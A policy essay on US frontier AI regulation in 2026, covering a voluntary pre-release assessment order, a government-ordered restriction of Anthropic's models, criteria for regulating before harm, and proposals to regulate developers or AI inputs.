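In 2026 the US government began to influence the release of models without a licensing law. On June 2 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order described the process as voluntary, and Just Security points out that mandatory licensing would have needed statutory authority. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The trigger for assessment is therefore a model's capability, which avoids the main problem with using compute as the trigger.

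Later that month the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer (Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under government pressure, first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. A White House official denied approving releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

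The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a developer's main product under criteria the public has never seen. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls releases could demand other concessions, including over what models may say.

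These are serious objections to secret and informal approval, but Congress could address many of them in a statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The test questions could stay classified, since developers might otherwise train their models to pass them. The Fable episode also shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model, though the withdrawal harmed customers who had done nothing wrong.

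### Three conditions for acting before harm

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to regulate frontier models before they cause harm. Some harms cannot be undone, and paying damages after a pandemic would do little good. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems, which is few enough to supervise. Those firms control the weights and training records, so outsiders cannot investigate many risks without their help.

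Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at a technology when all three of these conditions hold:

- Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

They illustrate the first with nuclear power. Radioactive contamination is so severe and lasting that governments control nuclear materials and set safety rules for each plant in advance. Their example for the second is fake intimate images, which already have many victims and cause well-documented harm. A law could require image generators to have filters. Their example for the third is facial recognition, which some American cities and states have restricted because those governments judged the threat to privacy greater than the benefits.

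The conditions are harder to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. A legislature can satisfy the first condition by reasoning about the harm, because it can know before any disaster that a bankrupt company can't pay for one.

Experiments can supply some of the evidence needed to judge whether a model makes an attack easier. In an early study of biological threats, OpenAI compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study measured access to information and left out the laboratory and materials an attacker would need. A better experiment could have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. This would show whether the model helped with those tasks, but someone would still have to judge how closely they resemble dangerous ones.

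The third condition causes the most trouble. Wang and colleagues themselves say it is nearly impossible to put a precise probability on catastrophic harm. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 1,000. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is $5 billion a year by the first estimate and $5 million by the second. The condition therefore does not settle whether to adopt the rule, which depends almost entirely on which expert is right.

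Legislators could begin with lighter duties, such as reporting test results, and use what they learn to decide whether to add stricter rules. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for starting with transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within a year or two, which leaves little time to gather evidence and then legislate. A legislature could save time by deciding in advance which findings would bring stricter rules into force. Wang and colleagues mention a similar proposal to map particular AI capabilities to appropriate policy responses.

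### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these disputes by regulating large developers as companies. Their rules would cover any firm that spends, or plans to spend, at least $1 billion a year on research and development. They compare AI development with banking, where a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe service dangerous. By contrast, pills already in a pharmacy rarely become riskier because of something their maker does later.

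Such a law could address dangers that a rule on individual models would miss. One is the theft of a secret training method, which would let another country build powerful models of its own. Another could arise when a company has two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own safety test even though the two would be dangerous together.

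A developer could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and report major decisions as they happened. Regulators would then not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, and the reports would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that labour and banking law already have ways of treating closely connected companies as one. They also expect attempts to evade the law to be obvious when so few firms are involved.

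Dangerous models from smaller developers are a bigger problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to it. If the cost of developing a given capability fell at the slowest rate estimated for compute, a capability that cost $1 billion would cost $100 million about two years later. A billion-dollar trigger would still cover the firms at the frontier, but not others that had caught up with last year's frontier. It would also miss people who alter published weights and small firms like the one behind the 2022 toxicity experiment.

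A law that targets the system would still need to specify what developers must do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined already require security measures, such as protecting model weights, and that most protect whistleblowers. But ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

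Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body with legal powers under government supervision. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules and could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could update technical rules faster than Congress, but the companies might write rules that suit themselves. Lawfare argues that careful design of its governance and supervision could limit that risk.

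### Regulating the inputs

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* proposes a wider change, in which policy focuses on the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it, the computing power and data they use, and who controls the models. He therefore supports rules on developers, as well as measures on access to AI and how its profits are shared.

Leicht thinks that rules on harmful results don't account for AI's benefits. A model's ability to explain things makes it a good tutor for children but also useful to criminals. A court hearing a crime victim's claim doesn't reduce the damages because the same model taught a million children to read. He also expects responsibility to become harder to assign as AI agents act more independently, especially when several people share an agent or give it vague instructions.

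His third argument concerns effects that build up across society. His example is the claim that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If that is true, nobody could have seen it by assessing the first iPhone or any one app. This is a fair criticism of product-by-product approval, but it is unclear which input a government should have regulated instead. Limiting the supply of phone chips would have been a very crude way to protect teenagers, and officials would still have needed to measure the harm to know they should act.

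Regulating inputs would be most useful for risks that arise before release. A rule on products for sale would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally, but a transparency duty on developers could reveal it. Controls on computing power could slow unsafe training runs wherever developers depended on the same suppliers, but they would become less effective as training became more efficient. *The Closing Window* warns that these controls would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

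Leicht accepts that his approach would allow some preventable harms, including scams, lost jobs and crimes that AI makes easier. He says he has seen no way to prevent them without blocking the technology's wider benefits. That is too pessimistic about narrow output rules. A ban on publishing fake intimate images, or a duty to give suicidal users crisis line details, does little to hold back medical research or tutoring. Without such rules, a developer could meet every duty on its spending, security and computing power while its chatbot told someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room.
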